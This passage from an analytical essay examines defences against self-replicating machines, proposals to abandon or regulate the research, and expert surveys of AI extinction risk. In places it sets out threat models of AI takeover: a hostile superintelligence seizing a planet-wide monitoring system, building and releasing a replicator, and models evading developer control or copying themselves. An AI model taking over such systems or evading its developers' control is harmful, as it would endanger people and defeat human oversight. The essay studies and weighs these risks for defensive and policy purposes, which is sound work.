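Here M_def and M_att are the total masses of the defenders and the attackers, t_d is the time a defender needs to find and disable one attacker, and τ is the attackers' replication time. If t_d is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, the defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. Freitas expected t_d to be much shorter than τ. This is reasonable in a dense swarm, where targets are everywhere. When only a few attackers are left, finding each one could take far longer than 100 seconds, and the defenders would then need a much larger force to disable them all.

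Freitas proposed constant surveillance. He estimated that 10²¹ monitoring robots, with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic meters, could visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, using roughly a thousandth of the power people generated in 2000. If a redwood tree contained one milligram of hostile machines, the monitors would find the first of them in about a tenth of a second. A single replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds would need around 45 minutes to produce that milligram, so the monitors would catch the outbreak very early.

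Freitas conceded that once the attackers stop multiplying and start destroying, only defenses prepared in advance remain fully effective. He also assumed that both sides have equally good technology, but a superintelligence attacking people who had no comparable AI would have far better technology than they did, and it would choose when to begin.

None of this removes Bostrom's worry that the weapon would be ready before the defence. Even with every advantage in a fight, the defenders could lose because nobody had built their machines yet. To avoid this, governments would have to pay for an enormous defence before anyone had made the weapon.

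In his late 2000 response to Freitas's proposals, Joy called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it (quoted in Freitas and Merkle). Jacobstein accepts that skilled attackers could program an artificial immune system to attack itself, and recommends several layers of security.

Random mistakes would be fairly harmless. If the monitors wrongly destroyed one cell in every trillion they examined, they would kill about 300 trillion healthy cells a year, roughly the number in ten human bodies. Nobody would notice that loss if it were spread over all the plants and animals on Earth. But a systematic mistake, such as a recognition rule that also matched wheat, could cause a famine.

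Freitas preferred defenders that cannot copy themselves, which limits the damage a malfunction could do. But a superintelligence that took over the monitoring system would control about two million robots for every square meter of the Earth's surface, some of them already inside people. It would not need to build or spread a replicator. Joy's objection is much stronger when the threat is a hostile superintelligence than when it is an ordinary malfunction.

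### Giving up the research

Joy wanted people to avoid acquiring the dangerous knowledge. His main example was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. He argued that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue nations and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 extended the principle to other countries. Joy also recalled the Baruch Plan of 1946, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan.

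He admitted that compliance would be hard to check, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and dangerous research would look much like ordinary research. He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, along with new protection for trade secrets and an ethical code that would require scientists to report violations. The environmental writer Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama later joined his call for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004).

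The biological weapons treaty is an awkward model. It has no inspectors, and Hughes (2007) points out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their programs after signing it. The secret work was also unsafe. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American decision may still have been right, since Joy's argument for it does not depend on everyone else complying.

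Reynolds, a law professor who took part in the Monterey workshop, argued that a ban on nanotechnology would fail for four reasons. A narrow definition would leave out most of the research that leads to assemblers, while a broad one would cover chipmaking and much of biotechnology. Researchers could easily hide the work, since many built their own microscopes. Honest laboratories would have to wait for officials to approve their experiments. Finally, even a ban that stopped 99.999 percent of the research would leave the rest to rogue states, and nobody else could build defences.

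The last reason is the most important, but it is weaker than it looks. If success depends partly on luck, an imperfect ban can still help. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1 percent chance per year of producing a dangerous replicator. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent a year, and a ban that stopped 99 of them would reduce it to 1 percent. Reynolds therefore has to show that losing the defences would do more harm than having fewer attempts would prevent. He may be right in this case, because Freitas's nets would require the same kind of manufacturing as the replicators.

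One of Reynolds's historical examples, which Freitas and Merkle repeat, is less persuasive. He claims that German missiles hit London, and not the other way around, because Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875. But the missiles came almost 70 years after the ban, and the German army had paid for its own rocket program, so the ban probably explains very little.

Hughes agreed with Joy that the danger was real, but thought that governments would never give up such beneficial technologies. He also thought that a ban would stop defensive research, and that new technology might protect people from natural disasters such as pandemics and asteroids. He preferred global regulation with real powers of inspection, and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the safety of nuclear power and investigates suspected weapons programs. But he reported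 that neither the United States nor Russia would let inspectors visit nuclear sites whenever and wherever they chose, so his regulator, like Joy's ban, would face resistance from governments.

The two sides hardly disagreed about free-living replicators. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building "autonomous foraging replicators," with exceptions for biology and computer simulations. Freitas and Merkle later supported a moratorium or outright ban on the most dangerous systems and lighter rules for the rest. They compared this to the law on pyrotechnics, under which anyone can buy a highway flare but only military specialists can get high-yield plastic explosives. They objected to Joy's plan because it would also stop research on assemblers. By late 2003 Joy was saying that people should "give the good guys a head start," which is close to Bostrom's policy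 of developing defences first.

A ban on only free-living replicators would avoid several of the problems Reynolds raises. It is easier to define, and it would cost industry little because a molecular factory does not need to survive outdoors. It would not stop a secret project, however.

### What earlier restrictions achieved

The Foresight Guidelines follow a precedent from biology. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment involving a tumor virus and the gut bacterium *E. coli* because some colleagues feared it might create an infectious form of cancer. In 1974 he and other leading scientists publicly asked researchers to stop certain experiments, and nearly all did. Scientists met at Asilomar, in California, the next year to work out safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976 for the research it funded. The rules called for secure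 laboratories and for organisms too weak to survive outside them. Many companies followed them voluntarily.

Reynolds considered this the most successful control of a technology in the twentieth century. It shows that scientists will accept a short, specific pause that their own colleagues have asked for. But engineered bacteria proved much less dangerous than people had feared, and the government gradually relaxed the rules, so the episode is a poor test of whether such rules could contain something dangerous. Biologists could also learn about the risk from organisms they already had, while nobody has a molecular replicator to study.

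The Foresight Guidelines never had the same authority. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, which employed both Freitas and Merkle. Jacobstein, who revised the Guidelines repeatedly, wrote that their open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made them hard to accept.

The 2024 call not to create mirror bacteria is a better test of relinquishment, because some of the scientists who made it were giving up a goal of their own. A living mirror cell is easy to define, and researchers can stop trying to make one without abandoning most related work. But nobody has yet had to abandon one that was nearly finished.

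In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of safety. The subjects included self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release in natural environments, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. The Foresight Guidelines had influenced the wording.

The law that President George W. Bush signed that December required only studies and placed no limits on what anyone could build. One study was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which Reynolds considered nearly pointless because researchers had already demonstrated it. Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law required only this study, but another clause kept a study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines and their release. Congress had dropped the distribution of molecular manufacturing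 from that clause. In 2006 the National Research Council reported that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would eventually be able to do.

### AI rules that mention self-replication

Recent rules and proposals are mostly about software. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, whose obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves." Under a voluntary code that accompanies the law, developers assessing a model should consider whether it can self-replicate and whether it can control physical systems, which a program would need to do to build anything. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models that evade their developer's control but does not mention self-replication.

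The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. The explanation accompanying the call lists, as one possible limit, a ban on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human permission, though the short text of the call does not mention self-replication. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

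The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, mainly targets intelligence. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). It has not become law.

An effective ban on superintelligence would remove the adversary that could defeat all the design safeguards, whether or not that adversary could copy itself. The ban might also be easier to enforce than one on nanotechnology, at least at first, because training the largest models takes huge data centers full of specialized chips. Enforcement would be much harder after someone had copied a finished model, since running a model takes far less equipment than training it. The ban would not stop people from designing a mindless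 replicator without a superintelligence's help, and neither the European nor the Californian rules limit machines that build physical copies of themselves.

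## What experts and forecasters estimate

No known survey covers the danger from superintelligent machines that copy themselves outdoors. The closest estimates of likelihood are for nanotechnology and AI as separate dangers, and nearly all the recent ones are about AI.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire that asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers but not the number of respondents.

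| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
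| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The extinction estimate for nanotechnology weapons is ten times the estimate for a nanotechnology accident, which fits Bostrom's 2002 ranking. But Bostrom helped run the survey, and many of the people attending probably knew his work, so the result is not independent support for his ranking. Neither nanotechnology entry mentions self-replication, so the 5 percent also covers factory-made weapons that don't copy themselves.

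The median estimate for AI was 5 percent, both for a billion deaths and for extinction. The respondents apparently thought that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would probably go on to kill the rest. The survey had no separate entry for a superintelligence that used replicators. Respondents could have counted that scenario under AI, nanotechnology weapons or both, so adding the two figures might count the same disaster twice.

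Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency of people to give a higher total probability when the possibilities are listed separately. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that in 2008 a group of people worried about catastrophes considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to end humanity.

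### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Respondents were asked to assume that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

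Each researcher also received one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

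Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second median should be no higher than the first. It is twice as high, partly because people answer in round numbers. When about half of them choose 10 percent or more, a shift of a few percentage points in that share is enough to move the median from 5 percent to 10 percent.

None of the questions was about replicators, and "disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive, so the answers give only an upper limit on each researcher's estimate of extinction by superintelligent replicators. A researcher who gives 5 percent to extinction or disempowerment by AI could consistently give extinction by replicators any probability from almost zero to 5 percent.

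Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. To avoid attracting mainly worried people, the group paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand. Only about a tenth of those who answered had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities, perhaps because studying the risks worried them or because they were already worried when they began. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he objected to how the questions were framed.

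### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections) to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The question did not include disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report the median estimates.

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
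| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |

The existential risk experts' estimate was close to the 5 percent that the Oxford audience gave to nearly the same question. The AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two and often have many similar past cases. The experts know more about the subject, but people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose a career in preventing one.

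The tournament's organizers also found that such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They asked college graduates about the risk from AI in two ways, one of which included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. The two sets of answers differed by a factor of almost a million. Experts who are used to small probabilities may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that the phrasing doesn't affect them.

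### Newer surveys and who answers them

University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 percent thought the reverse. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

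Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard that used nearly the same question as the first one in the AI Impacts table. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers, and its median was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The Harvard question specified "unimpeded" AI development and was asked more than two years later, but the answers probably differed mainly because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of existential risk specialists gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

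Some surveys measure risk tolerance or policy preferences rather than probability estimates. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers. Sixty-one percent put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Respondents chose their own limits, which could have been 1 percent for one person and 30 percent for another. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favor slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favor this even if they thought the risk was only 1 percent.

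Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 AI models the first AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing that probably included the earlier surveys. Kauk found that 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

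### Warnings and doubts in 2026

Such estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Several researchers then gave figures of their own. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them:

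- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put extinction above 10 percent within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent, with no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

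Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, became more alarmed during the autumn. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He did not put a number on "high," and a takeover need not involve extinction or replicators.

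Lists of such estimates often combine answers to different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives estimates of the chance of "doom" ranging from Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20 percent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent, and warns that people mean different things by the word. Its 46 percent figure for Christiano comes from a 2023 post, in which he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

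Equally prominent researchers think the danger is negligible. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has put the risk below 0.01 percent. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the arguments "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and said they help AI companies recruit. Recruitment may explain why a company would repeat the warnings, but it is a poor explanation of why someone would resign over them. Guerrero-Saade's criticism of the arguments themselves is stronger, since Coxon admitted he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

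### What the numbers can show

A median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction summarizes what a group of people believed when asked. An airline can estimate the risk of a crash from millions of past flights, but there is no such record of civilizations that built a superintelligence. The spread of answers is more informative than the median, because it shows that people who know the subject are still far from agreement.

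Comparing forecasts with outcomes, the usual way to decide whose probabilities to trust, barely works here. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6 percent chance of surviving to 2100 and the AI experts gave it 97 percent. These figures are too close for survival to show which group judged the risk better. A forecast of 70 percent within three years is much easier to test, but only if its condition is met.

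Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and the researchers' record is poor. In a 2023 survey, they expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics about 20 years after it wrote a bestselling novel, which would be 2043 at the earliest. AI settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem about three years after the survey, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reports.

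Their dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but did not expect machines to be able to do every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. A year earlier, their date for tasks had been 2060. These errors are a good reason to doubt any estimate that relies on having decades to prepare. They do not show whether the extinction estimates are too low or too high, since AI could arrive early and be safe.

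### Multiplying the links

Nobody has surveyed people about this scenario, so anyone who wants a probability has to calculate one. The usual method is to break the event into steps, estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those chances. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Invented chance, given the steps above | Running product |
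|---|---|---|
| People build a superintelligence by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| It, or whoever controls it, sets out to harm people | 20% | 16% |
| It manages to build a free-living replicator | 30% | 4.8% |
| It releases the replicator outdoors | 25% | 1.2% |
| Defenders fail to stop the spread | 50% | 0.6% |

The result is 0.6 percent, but it depends heavily on the third step. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could almost certainly design such a machine might put that step at 90 percent, which gives 1.8 percent. Someone who thinks the chemistry is practically impossible might put it at 0.1 percent, which gives 0.002 percent, a 900-fold difference with every other step unchanged.

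Someone who thinks these two views are equally likely to be right should use their average, about 45 percent, which gives 0.9 percent. Being unsure about the chemistry therefore only halves the higher figure. The result of this step is very small only if one is nearly certain that the replicator cannot be built.

The third step's probability is estimated "given the steps above." Suppose people thought there was only a 2 percent chance, averaged over all possible futures, that anyone would build a free-living replicator by 2100. Using that figure for the third step would cut the result to 0.04 percent, which would be too low if a hostile superintelligence is much more likely than anyone else to succeed.

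Adding steps to the chain can make almost any outcome look unlikely. If someone split the release into four stages and gave each a seemingly reasonable 50 percent, the chance of a release would fall from 25 to about 6 percent, and the final estimate would fall to 0.15 percent. The chain also leaves out other routes, such as people building and releasing a mindless replicator without a superintelligence. Each route needs its own chain, and the results have to be added together.

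Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, shows how one input can dominate a published calculation. He imagines *N* biologists who each have a probability *P* of ending civilization in any year. For small *P*, civilization has an even chance of lasting

t ≈ ln 2 / (NP)

years. With 3,000 biologists and a one-in-a-million chance each, that is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one biologist shortens it by 28 days, and Sotos concludes that superintelligence is at most a secondary concern.

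Sotos also considers a more dangerous machine, starting from the Oxford survey's estimate of a 5 percent chance that AI would kill a billion people by 2100. He generously raises this to 5 percent *per year*, which would cut the 231 years to about 13. He keeps his conclusion because he expects tens of thousands of dangerous biologists to appear before such a machine does. Spreading the 5 percent over the survey's 92 years would cut the time only to about 195 years. But the respondents' 5 percent also allowed for the possibility that nobody would build a superintelligence by 2100, so it is too low for a calculation that assumes one already exists.
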